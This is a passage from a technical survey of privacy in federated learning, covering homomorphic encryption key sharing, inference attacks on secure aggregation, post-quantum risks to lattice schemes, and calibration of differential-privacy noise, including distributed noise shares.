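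When the server multiplies two ciphertexts, the exponents m₁ and m₂ add, so the product is an encryption of m₁ + m₂. For example, if N = 15, the values 5 and 7 can encrypt to 68 and 169. The ciphertexts' product is 17 modulo 225, which anyone who knows the primes 3 and 5 can decrypt to 12. Because r is random, two encryptions of the same value look unrelated.

A real N has hundreds of digits, far more than one parameter needs, so clients pack several values into one number, leaving room between them for carries. For example, (5, 7) can become 5007 and (9, 8) can become 9008. Their sum, 14015, unpacks to 14 and 15.

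BFV and CKKS pack much more into each ciphertext. They encode a list of values as a polynomial with n coefficients, and adding two encrypted polynomials adds all the values at once. Yıldırım and colleagues explain that BFV computes exactly on integers, while CKKS handles fixed-point numbers approximately and so suits machine learning better. A CKKS ciphertext with n = 8,192 holds up to 4,096 numbers, so an update with a million parameters fills 245 ciphertexts. The size of these ciphertexts and the time needed to process them affect the choice between masks and encryption.

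### Who holds the decryption key

In the simplest arrangement, all clients share one secret key, which the server does not have. Yıldırım and colleagues describe such a federated system, built on an improved Paillier scheme, and point out that the server needs only one dishonest client to read the others' updates. The server forwards a ciphertext to that client, who decrypts it. The risk may be tolerable with three well-known hospitals, but with a thousand clients, a single bribed or hacked one exposes all the others' updates from every round that used the key.

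Splitting the key removes this weak point. In the learning with errors notation above, a ciphertext is c = As + Te + x, and decryption starts by subtracting As. Each of the three hospitals holds a share sᵢ of the key, with s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = s. To decrypt, each hospital returns its own Asᵢ plus a fresh random error, and the server subtracts all three results from the encrypted sum. The fresh error is essential because A is public, so anyone who received the exact Asᵢ could solve for sᵢ.

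In xMK-CKKS, a multi-key version of CKKS that Yıldırım and colleagues review, every client must help with each decryption, so no smaller group can decrypt a ciphertext. However, K − 1 of the K clients can still find the last one's update by subtracting their own updates from the decrypted sum. If one client goes offline, nobody can decrypt. Designs for unreliable clients therefore let any t key holders decrypt together, but t dishonest key holders can then decrypt any ciphertext. The table assumes that the parties follow the protocol but pool what they know.

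| Arrangement | Who can read one client's update | When a client drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks, threshold t | The server with t clients | The round finishes if t clients remain |
| HE with one shared key | The server with any one client | The others can still decrypt |
| HE with any t key shares | The server with t key holders | The others can decrypt if t key holders remain |
| HE with all K key shares | The server with K − 1 clients, by subtraction | Nobody can decrypt |

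Even if the key is split, a malicious server can submit the small hospital's ciphertext for decryption and claim it is the sum. The key holders therefore have to check what they decrypt, for example by receiving all the ciphertexts and adding them up themselves.

Masks and encryption also hide bad contributions. A client that sends 60 instead of 6 distorts the total, and the server cannot identify the client responsible. Some protocols require clients to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden update stays within the permitted length and reveals nothing else about it.

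### What the sum still reveals

Hiding an update among others works badly when there are few others, and it fails when one client's data is distinctive. If only one client typed the name of a rare disease, the input row for that word in the summed update is exactly that client's row. The server can't tell from this row alone who typed the name, but other words in the sum may identify the client.

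Whether a crowd hides a single record depends on its size relative to the model. Suppose that the sum contains the gradients of N records and that each gradient has d components, which vary independently and with the same spread s around a known mean. To test a candidate record, the server computes that record's gradient and measures how strongly the sum points in the same direction. If the record is present, it adds about s²d to this score. The other records add a random amount of typical size s²√(dN). The separation, in standard deviations, is therefore about

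√(d / N)

With a million parameters and 10,000 records, this value is 10, and the server is almost always right. With a million records it is 1, and the server does only somewhat better than guessing. Real gradients have correlated components, so they behave as if d were much smaller, and many local steps further reduce the server's accuracy. But large models have far more parameters than a typical round has records.

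Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*. In their attack, the server sees the sum of a single round's updates and tries to tell which of two possible updates a client submitted. They treated the other clients' updates as noise protecting that client and found that the protection was weak, because independent updates do not hide one another well in high dimensions. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a more reassuring result, proving that the leak about one client, measured as mutual information, shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of clients. The two findings are compatible. A leak that halves when the number of clients doubles may still be large if it started out large, and mutual information is an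 average over possible datasets, so it is a poor measure of the risk to the most unusual patient.

Repeated rounds add to the problem. Suppose the three hospitals take part two at a time and their values stay at 5, 7 and 9. The server sees the sums 12, 14 and 16. These total 42 and count each value twice, so the three values add up to 21. Subtracting each pair's sum from 21 gives 9, 7 and 5, which no single round would have revealed. In practice updates change as the model learns, so the server gets approximations, which are most accurate late in training, when little changes from round to round. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Ali and colleagues, 2021) showed that when clients are selected at random, the number of rounds needed to expose individual models grows only linearly with the number of clients. The paper proposes sorting clients into fixed batches whose members always take part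 together. The server can then never learn more than a batch's total, but there is less freedom in choosing who trains.

Hiding from the server which clients took part in each round gives limited protection. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) shows that a server can reconstruct the participation records from the observed sums and the usual device statistics, such as how often each client participated, and then separate the individual updates. The attack worked with up to thousands of participants, and ordinary inference attacks worked much better on the separated updates than on the sums.

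The server can infer a property of each client's data without recovering the individual updates. In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) trained a simple linear model to score an update for a property, such as whether it came from data containing a certain record. Because the model is linear, the score of the summed update equals the sum of the clients' scores. Each round therefore gives the server one equation in the clients' unknown scores, and with enough rounds it can estimate them all. The server only observes the process, and the clients cannot detect the attack. The same method can identify clients who send corrupted updates, which an operator may regard as a benefit.

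POSEIDON, a system that Yıldırım and colleagues discuss, avoids these attacks during training by keeping the model encrypted from one round to the next, so that nobody sees any round's sum. Yıldırım and colleagues point out that because the clients cannot read the model they compute on, it is hard to judge when to stop training or to notice a client whose poor data are degrading the model. Once the parties decrypt the finished model, it is as open to attack as any other.

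### A server that shapes the model or the group

Secure aggregation guarantees a correct sum of whatever the clients submit, but a malicious server can influence what they submit. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2022) had the server send the real model to one target and a sabotaged model to everyone else. In the sabotaged model, one layer's biases are so low that its ReLU functions output zero for every input, which makes the gradients of that layer's weights zero. The sum over all clients for that layer is therefore the target's gradient. The attack works equally well with any number of clients and against any aggregation protocol.

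The proposed remedy adds little overhead. Each client mixes a fingerprint of the model it received into the seed for its masks. If two clients received different models, their masks don't cancel, and the server ends up with random numbers. With homomorphic encryption, the clients can instead compare fingerprints before they help decrypt.

A server that sends every client the same tampered model has a harder task. With the sorting layer described earlier, it recovers an image only if no other image falls into the same bin. In a rough calculation with 1,000 equally likely bins and 64 images, each image is alone with probability 0.999⁶³, or 94%, so the server should recover about 60 images. Guo and colleagues recovered 60 or 61. If 100 clients with 64 images each contribute to a secure sum, the probability falls to 0.17%, and the server can expect to recover about 11 of the 6,400 images. To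 restore the 94% success rate, it would need a layer a hundred times as wide, which clients would notice.

*LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gets around this by sending each client its own customised convolution filters, which keep the clients' gradients separate even after the server adds them. With 100 clients training by federated averaging, earlier attacks recovered less than 1% of the images, while *LOKI* recovered 76% to 86% in a single round and could link each image to the client it came from. The fingerprint in the mask seed should defeat this attack, because the attack depends on giving clients different parameters. Without that check, being part of a large group gives clients little protection.

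The server can also choose the group. If it invites one real client and creates 999 fake ones, it knows every update except the real client's, which it can recover by subtracting the others from the total. Neither a minimum group size nor a better cipher prevents this. Clients need evidence that the other participants are real, such as keys certified by an independent party or a random selection that they can verify. If each client adds only a small share of the noise and relies on the others for the rest, a group of fake clients also removes most of the noise.

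### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

All these protocols assume that some mathematical problem is too hard for the attacker. Elliptic-curve key agreement relies on the difficulty of finding the secret number by which someone multiplied a known point on a curve. Paillier relies on a problem related to factoring, and anyone who can factor N can decrypt. A large enough quantum computer would solve both problems, but nobody has built one yet.

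This is already a practical concern for federated learning, because the server can store what it receives today. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can; the software developer Tsai (2026) quotes the advisory in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Masked updates are especially exposed because, in a normal round, the server obtains the personal mask of every client whose update arrived, so only the pairwise masks keep the updates secret. If someone breaks the key agreement in ten years, a server that kept its records can unmask all of those updates, and a patient's diagnosis may still be sensitive then.

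BFV and CKKS rely on Ring-LWE, a structured form of learning with errors (LWE). They build the matrix A from a single polynomial with n coefficients rather than choosing it fully at random, so each row is a shifted copy of the previous one with some signs changed. This saves a lot of space and time. Engineers have usually ignored this structure when estimating the security of such schemes. *Estimating the Security of Ring Learning with Errors* (2022) treats a Ring-LWE problem as an ordinary LWE problem of the same total size, provided that no known attack using the ring structure outperforms the best general attacks.

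On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced an attack that does exploit it. Its AI had found a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a review group that included cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, gives the running time, leaving aside polynomial factors in the input length, as

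n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here n is the degree, the number of coefficients in each polynomial, and k is the rank, the number of polynomial components. The formula covers module lattices built on one family of rings, the power-of-two cyclotomic rings. For a fixed rank, the running time is n^O(log n). Anthropic reported no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

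The result is asymptotic, so it describes how the attack's running time grows with n, not how long the attack would take at the sizes in use. If the running time is n^(c·log n), its exponent as a power of two grows with the square of log n. Doubling n from 8,192 to 16,384 then increases the exponent by 16%, whereas the exponent of an attack that takes time exponential in n would double. For the smallest parameter sets of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for post-quantum key exchange and signatures, CIRG estimates that the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that no practical attack exists. The standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, much smaller than the attack requires.

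Homomorphic encryption scales differently from these standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing the rank while n stays at 256. Ring-LWE schemes have a rank of one and instead raise n, commonly to between 4,096 and 65,536. CIRG points out that the new algorithm's speed-up applies as n grows. Before the paper was out, the quantum-computing theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though the huge constants made the attack impractical. He later added that the computation required is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, and that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve this, as Tsai (2026) reports in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. This dependence on rank gives less protection to Ring-LWE schemes because their rank stays at one.

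None of this breaks CKKS or BFV. No specialist assessment of homomorphic-encryption parameters appears to have been published by 5 December. The estimates for ML-KEM do not carry over because, as Ryan notes, the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. These differences could matter. After a 2024 paper claimed a quantum attack on lattice problems, the OpenFHE software library's forum discussion *The Paper* noted that the parameters of BFV and CKKS lay closer to the claimed range than those of Kyber, ML-KEM's forerunner. The claim turned out to contain an error. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, which gives example parameter sets for the common schemes, predates the new result.

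A separate line of classical attacks uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote under Smart's prompting, derives one such attack for Ring-LWE with secrets made of zeros and ones and extends it to other secrets. The attack depends on a theorem from other preprints, and the note disclaims any practical attack. The method would overtake conventional attacks only at astronomically large problem sizes.

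In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They did not name the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner. On 2 December, eight technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster move to the NIST standards in a statement published by Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

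The statement leaves open whether elliptic curves are secure. Designers of masking protocols can avoid relying on them alone by deriving each mask seed from two shared secrets, one from an elliptic curve and one from ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both. CIRG recommends such combinations, along with the highest security level an application can support and designs in which engineers can quickly replace a scheme. The change requires some extra messages from the clients and a dropout recovery adapted to the new keys.

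Homomorphic encryption is harder to change. Aaronson expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. Larger keys may be acceptable for aggregation, because the clients need only addition, which the formula c = As + Te + x supports without a ring. Systems that train on an encrypted model depend much more on the ring's speed. Switching to Paillier would not protect against quantum computers either, since they could factor N.

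## Setting the amount of noise

Secure aggregation leaves the sum of the updates exposed, so the sum needs noise. The standard method comes from *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), which adapted federated averaging. In each round, the server picks clients at random, limits the length of each client's update and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the combined updates. Software called a privacy accountant then calculates ε and δ for the whole training run. The calculations below assume at first that the server adds the noise honestly.

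### Choosing whom to protect

The designer has to decide whether the guarantee covers one record, one person or one client before choosing any numbers. Suppose a hospital guarantees ε = 0.5 for each record, and a patient has 20 records from 20 visits. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) notes that changing t records multiplies ε by t, so the guarantee for this patient as a whole weakens to ε = 10. An observer who starts with even odds that the data include a particular visit can reach at most 1.6 to 1. On whether the data include the patient at all, the limit is 22,000 to 1. Chronically ill patients get the least protection because they have the most records.

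One remedy is to make each person a single training example. *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026), which uses hospital records, has each person contribute exactly one sequence per pass over the data. Another is to compute one gradient from all of a person's records and limit that gradient's length.

On phones, a client is usually one person, so *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* recommends protecting whole clients there. Among hospitals, each client is a hospital. Protecting a whole hospital also protects its patients, since one patient's records can change only that hospital's update, but when there are few hospitals the noise is large relative to the updates. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, each hospital's update has length at most 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added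 to each parameter of the sum. The noise vector is then about √10,000 = 100 long. After division by three hospitals, it is about 33 times as long as the longest permitted update. If the hospitals instead limit each patient's gradient to length 1 and average over their 10,000 patients, the same noise has a length of about 0.01. Small consortia therefore have little choice but to protect individual patients rather than whole hospitals.

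### Clipping and the Gaussian mechanism

Clipping replaces an update u with

u · min(1, C / ‖u‖)

where ‖u‖ is the update's length. With C = 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), and an update of length 0.5 stays as it is. A low C removes much of what the long updates contribute, while a high C requires more noise. Clipping has to come after any weighting by dataset size, because a weight of 3 would turn an update of length C into one of length 3C.

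The server adds up the clipped updates and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every parameter of the sum. The number z is the noise multiplier. Removing one client moves the sum by at most C, which is 1/z standard deviations. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the direction in which the sum moved helps an attacker, however many parameters the model has. As Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, telling the two cases apart is exactly as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ = 1/z, both with standard deviation 1. This is μ-Gaussian differential privacy. The corresponding values of ε and δ satisfy

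δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the tables of Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give ε = 4.4 for z = 1 and ε = 2 for z = 2.

An older formula, z = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, is still common and appears in *Differential Privacy*, a documentation page for the open-source federated learning framework Flower. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives z = 4.8, although about 3.7 is enough. It also covers only a single release.

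These figures depend on what counts as a neighbouring dataset. Under the add-or-remove relation, one client joins or leaves. Under the zero-out relation, one client's update becomes zero. Both move the sum by at most C. Under the replace-one relation, a client's update can change from one extreme to the other, which moves the sum by 2C and doubles μ. Noise that gives ε = 2 under add-or-remove therefore gives only ε = 4.4 under replace-one. *Fed-IGTD* (2026), which protects whole institutions, incorrectly states that the sum moves by at most C even when a client changes its update arbitrarily, which is true only for joining and leaving. The calculations below use the add-or-remove relation for one client.

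### Counting the loss over many rounds

Together, T rounds of Gaussian releases with parameter μ are as revealing as one round with parameter μ√T. In the earlier example of a hundred rounds at ε = 0.1, simple addition gave a total of ε = 10. If each round uses Gaussian noise, this square-root rule gives about ε = 0.9 at the same total δ.

Random sampling lowers the loss further. If each client joins each round independently with probability q, known as Poisson sampling, a given client is absent from most rounds, and its data cannot affect those rounds directly. For a single round with δ = 0, sampling reduces ε to

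ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

so ε = 1 becomes 0.017 when one client in a hundred takes part. This reduction requires the attacker not to know who took part. It protects clients from someone who sees only the models, but a server that picks the participants, or anyone else who learns the list, faces only the noise.

No equally simple formula exists for many rounds of sampled Gaussian noise, so accountants compute the total numerically. A Rényi accountant measures each round's privacy loss on a scale that depends on a parameter α, adds up the rounds, and converts the total to ε. Two newer types, PLD and PRV accountants, track the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss and usually give smaller totals. *pfl-research* (2024), a simulation toolkit for private federated learning, includes all three.

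### A full calibration

TensorFlow's *Differential Privacy in TFF*, a tutorial for federated learning software, trains a digit-recognition network with about 200,000 parameters on the handwriting of 3,383 people, each treated as one client. It first tests how noise affects accuracy, using about 50 clients per round. After 100 rounds, accuracy was 80.5% without noise, 77.0% with z = 0.5, 70.9% with z = 0.75 and 38.3% with z = 1.

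The tutorial uses z = 0.5. With 50 clients per round, the noise on each parameter of the average is 0.5C / 50 = 0.01C. Using more clients per round allows a larger z with the same noise in the average. The tutorial finds that the smallest number of clients that gives ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ this way is 120, with z = 1.2. Each client then takes part in a round with probability q = 120 / 3,383 = 3.55%.

The accountant's result can be checked by hand. For a whole number α, the Rényi loss in one round is

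1/(α − 1) · ln Σₖ (α choose k) (1 − q)^(α−k) q^k e^(k(k−1)/(2z²))

with k running from 0 to α. The calculation for α = 8 is:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Noise on each parameter of the sum, with C = 1 | 1.2 |
| Noise on each parameter of the average | 0.01 |
| Rényi loss in one round | 0.00775 |
| Rényi loss over 100 rounds | 0.775 |
| Conversion to ε: add ln(7/8) + ln(1/(8δ))/7 | + 1.214 |
| Total ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 1.99 |

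A privacy accountant repeats this for many values of α and keeps the smallest ε. Here α = 7 gives 2.04 and α = 9 gives 2.19. C does not affect ε, because the noise scales with C.

The final model reached 79.6% accuracy, less than a percentage point below the model without noise, even though the noise vector in the average has length 0.01 × √200,000 ≈ 4.5 and the average update has length at most 1. This is possible because useful updates tend to point in the same direction from round to round, so they add up faster than the randomly directed noise. Over 100 rounds, the total of perfectly consistent updates grows 100-fold, while the total noise grows only 10-fold.

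Sampling provides much of the privacy in this example. A client takes part in 3.5 rounds on average. If an attacker knew that a client had taken part in exactly four rounds, that client's μ would be √4 / 1.2 = 1.67, which corresponds to ε = 8 instead of 2. Software has to handle these two cases differently. Flower's *Source code for flwr.supercore.privacy_accounting* records the sample size in every case, but does not use it to reduce the calculated privacy loss when the designer selects no amplification by sampling.

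The size of the population also limits how low ε can go. If all 3,383 people joined every round, z could rise to 33.8 without making the average noisier. The total would be μ = √100 / 33.8 = 0.30, or about ε = 1.1. To lower ε further with this method, the designer must add people, run fewer rounds or accept a less accurate model.

### Correlated noise for clients that cannot be sampled

A server cannot sample phones at random if it can reach them only when they are idle, charging and online. Correlated noise offers another way to reduce the error. In plain gradient descent, the model after n rounds depends on the running sum of all the updates, so independent noise accumulates and its standard deviation grows with √n. The server can instead subtract part of each round's noise in the next round. If ξₜ is fresh noise, round t uses

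ξₜ − λξₜ₋₁

with λ between 0 and 1. Most of the noise then cancels in the running sum.

An attacker can also add up the noisy updates to cancel the noise, so the fresh noise has to be larger by a factor of about 1/√(1 − λ²). This is still worthwhile because less noise builds up in the running sum. Over 100 rounds with λ = 0.9, the fresh noise is 2.3 times as large, but the standard deviation of the noise in the running sum is 3.2 instead of 10, at the same privacy level for a client that takes part once. In a 40-step example, Pillutla and colleagues found that correlating the noise raised the typical error of a single gradient from 1.10 to 1.70 but reduced that of the running sum from 6.02 to 2.34.

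Matrix mechanisms generalise this idea by writing the cancellation schedule as a matrix and choosing its entries to minimise the error. With the best schedules, the squared error grows only with a power of log n instead of with n. Researchers often call the resulting training method DP-FTRL, after the optimisation method "follow the regularised leader". According to *Gradient Descent with Linearly Correlated Noise* (2023), both the original DP-FTRL and its matrix version give better privacy than independent noise when designers cannot rely on sampling.

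The analysis requires limits on how often a client takes part and how many rounds pass in between, but participation need not be random or secret. A timer on the phone can enforce the gap. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) reports that one of Google's keyboard models, trained for 1,200 rounds with such a timer, has ε = 5.95 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. This approach needs extra memory or computation to reproduce earlier noise, and a client that ignores the timer gets weaker protection than the stated ε.

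### Central and local noise

*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes the local model, in which clients add noise to their own updates instead of trusting the server.

Suppose each of 1,000 clients adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. The variances add, so the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√1000, or about 31.6σ. A trusted server would add noise to the sum only once, with standard deviation σ. Dividing by 1,000 to get the average reduces these to 0.0316σ for the local design and 0.001σ for the central one. The local design would need a million clients to match the central figure. The gap is often wider, because local noise has to hide which of any two possible updates a client sent, and these can be 2C apart.

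The extra noise protects the sum more strongly, but designers rarely need that much. If secure aggregation hides everything but the sum, each client can add about σ/31.6 instead, for a total of σ.

### What a given ε means

The square-root rule makes μ easy to compute with, and μ can be converted directly into an attacker's success rate. The table assumes a very strong attacker who knows everyone else's data and wants to find out whether one target took part. The values of ε come from Kulynych and Honkela, and the detection rates come from *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025).

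| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Most members detected at 1% false alarms | Most members detected at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.9% | 15.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.4% | 21.7% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 20.4% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 37.2% | 76.4% |

The same figures bound the success of attacks that guess an attribute or reconstruct a record. If an attacker had a 10% chance of guessing a patient's diagnosis beforehand, a model with μ = 1 can raise that chance to at most 38.9%.

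A single pair (ε, δ) makes the privacy risk look much greater than the full analysis does. Gomez and colleagues analysed an image classifier trained with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Based on those two values alone, an attack could detect up to 99.95% of members at a 10% false-alarm rate, but the full analysis of the same training run lowers that limit to 61%. Values of ε are also hard to compare when δ differs. Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ protects better than noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, because its μ is lower (1.26 versus 1.31).

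Researchers disagree about whether large values of ε are acceptable. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) treats an ε of 1 or less as safe, but found that such values reduce accuracy unacceptably and concluded that true differential privacy seems unsuitable for machine learning. The accuracy objection has since weakened, at least for models pre-trained on public data. Gomez and colleagues reproduce results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A model trained from scratch was 56.8% accurate at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8, while one pre-trained on another image collection was 94.7% accurate at ε = 1 and 96.7% at ε = 8.

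The objection to large ε itself is stronger. If membership reveals a stigmatised disease, an attack that finds a fifth of the patients with a 1% false-alarm rate is a serious breach. The detection rates do show that ε = 8 gives useful protection, even though its nominal limit on the odds is about 3,000 to 1. Defenders of large values can also reply that real attackers know much less than the one in the table. Attacks on the trained model can test that claim but not prove it. If a designer has to follow an existing policy written for δ = 0, Kulynych and Honkela suggest μ = ε/5 as a cautious conversion, so a limit of ε = 1 becomes μ = 0.2.

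### Common errors

The ε = 2 in TensorFlow's tutorial covers only the final training run. The settings for that run were chosen using four trial runs on the same 3,383 people, one of them without noise. This is harmless with public handwriting samples, but with patient records the stated guarantee would be false. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that the privacy analysis has to include such repeated training. Ten runs with Gaussian noise at ε = 2 each have a combined ε of about 7.5. Specialised selection methods can reduce this increase, but Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, note that these methods still commonly raise ε considerably, and propose tuning on a random subset of the data. Tuning on public data avoids the increase.

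Training for longer than planned has a similar effect. In one experiment in the *Critical Review*, the noise was meant to give ε = 0.1, but the model needed 72 passes over the data and the actual value was 0.27. The experimenters repeated the process until they obtained 0.0999. If they chose each new setting based on the previous run, 0.0999 does not account for the earlier runs.

Another mistake is to set C from the private data, for example to the length of the longest update in the round. One unusual client can then change how the server clips everyone else's updates, so removing that client may change the sum by much more than C. The amount of noise also reveals that the client took part. A designer can instead choose C using public data or use adaptive clipping, as the tutorial does. Adaptive clipping adjusts C using a noisy count of the updates shorter than the current limit, and the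 accountant has to include that count.

An ε for a single round is a poor measure of the finished model's privacy. With Gaussian noise and no sampling, a client that takes part in 100 rounds at ε = 1 each has a total ε of more than 14, even under the square-root rule.

The sampling in the code also has to match the sampling in the privacy analysis. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) point out in *JAX-Privacy* that privacy accounting often assumes Poisson sampling, while typical training code shuffles the data and takes fixed-size batches. This mismatch barely affects accuracy but invalidates the stated privacy guarantee. Ordinary tests rarely catch such errors, because a model with too little noise trains smoothly and scores better.

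## Adding noise in small shares under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets clients add the noise that a trusted server would otherwise add. If the sum needs noise with standard deviation σ, each of 1,000 clients adds independent noise with standard deviation σ/√1000, about 0.032σ, and then masks or encrypts its update. The variances of these shares add up to σ², so the sum the server receives already includes the required noise. This sum is as accurate as one with noise added centrally, and the server never receives the exact sum. *DisAgg* (2026) calls this arrangement by its usual name, distributed differential privacy.

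### Turning an update into noisy integers

*The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) sets out a complete procedure. We can illustrate it with the four-parameter update (0.9, 0, 0, 0), a clipping bound of C = 1 and a grid spacing of γ = 0.1.

1. The client clips the update to length C. This update is shorter than 1, so it stays as it is.
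2. The client divides by γ and gets (9, 0, 0, 0).
3. It rotates the result with random signs and a fixed matrix that all clients share. Rotation preserves the length but spreads a large value over all the parameters, here (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5).
4. It rounds each value up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average right. A value of 4.2 would become 5 one time in five. Here the result might be (4, 5, 5, 4).
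5. It adds a whole-number noise share to each value, say (1, −2, 0, 1), reduces the results modulo m and passes (5, 3, 5, 5) to secure aggregation.

The server receives the sum, reverses the rotation and multiplies by γ.

Masks work on integers, so the clients have to round their values. When they draw whole-number noise after rounding, the privacy analysis can work with exactly the numbers that the server receives. A privacy guarantee for the unrounded sum would not carry over if they added ordinary Gaussian noise first and rounded afterwards. The post-processing rule would not apply, because the unrounded sum does not determine the sum of the rounded values. For example, 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.8, as do 0.6 and 0.2, but after each value is rounded to the nearest integer, the first pair adds up to 0 and the second to 1.

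The discrete Gaussian distribution gives each integer k a probability proportional to e^(−k²/2s²), where s is the size of one client's share in grid steps. A sum of discrete Gaussians is only approximately a discrete Gaussian, and the difference weakens the privacy guarantee. For 1,000 clients and a million parameters, the bound that Kairouz and colleagues proved adds 0.57 to a privacy parameter comparable to μ when s = 1, and less than 10⁻¹² when s = 2. The guarantee can be much weaker when shares are smaller than one grid step. With 10,000 clients and s = 0.5, Capano and colleagues report a privacy bound a million times larger than for the Skellam distribution.

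Skellam noise is the difference between two Poisson-distributed counts, and a sum of Skellam shares is again Skellam noise. Capano and colleagues prefer it for noise shares because it matches the accuracy of continuous Gaussian noise with 16-bit numbers, and sampling from the discrete Gaussian can be up to 40% slower. Binomial noise comes from counting heads in a series of coin flips, and binomial shares also sum to binomial noise. However, Capano and colleagues know of no modern accounting method for it, so a designer may add more noise than necessary. In the Poisson-binomial mechanism, the client uses its clipped value to set the bias of a coin and sends the number of heads, instead of adding noise to the value.

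### How many bits each value needs

If a value in the noisy sum exceeds the range of the modulus m, it wraps around and is off by m. This reduces accuracy but doesn't weaken privacy, since the server could compute the wrapped sum from the full noisy sum. A coarser grid makes wrap-around rarer because the same values span fewer steps. But it also increases the rounding error, and random rounding can lengthen an update beyond C, so the noise has to grow as well.

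With C = 1, γ = 0.001 and 2²⁰ (about a million) parameters, rounding could at worst double the update's length. Kairouz and colleagues have the client repeat the rounding until the length falls below a tighter limit, here 1.12. The noise then has to be 12% larger instead of 102%.

They choose γ so that the range covers a fixed number of standard deviations of the sum. The table applies this rule to 1,000 clients, 2²⁰ parameters, C = 1 and a noise multiplier of 1, with three standard deviations on either side. The table also allows for all the updates pointing the same way.

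| Bits per value | Grid spacing γ | Extra noise needed because of rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00013 | 0.2% |
| 14 | 0.00052 | 3.5% |
| 12 | 0.0031 | 88% |
| 10 | No spacing works | – |

At 10 bits, a coarser grid lengthens the updates, which requires more noise, which requires an even coarser grid, and the calculation never settles.

With a range of three standard deviations, about 0.3% of the values wrap around in each round. Widening the range to four standard deviations reduces this to 0.006%. The wider range needs only 0.4% extra noise at 16 bits, but at 12 bits no spacing works any more. The 16-bit update takes 2.1 megabytes before any protocol overhead. The largest possible total of 1,000 16-bit numbers would need 26 bits, as in the earlier masking example, but the rotation makes such totals so unlikely that the designer can ignore them.

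### Dropouts and colluding clients

If 100 of the 1,000 clients drop out, the sum lacks their noise shares. The noise variance falls to 0.9σ², so its standard deviation falls to 0.949σ. The same happens if 100 clients stay but reveal their shares to the server, which can then subtract them. For one round with σ = C and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε rises from 4.4 to about 4.7. If half the clients reveal their shares, the standard deviation falls to 0.707σ and ε rises to about 6.6.

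Small groups are more exposed. If each of the three hospitals adds noise of σ/√3, the small and medium hospitals can subtract their own noise and updates from the total. This reduces the noise protecting the large hospital to 0.577σ and raises ε from 4.4 to 8.4.

The simplest remedy is for everyone to add more. To tolerate t colluding clients and s dropouts among n clients, each one adds noise with variance

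σ² / (n − t − s)

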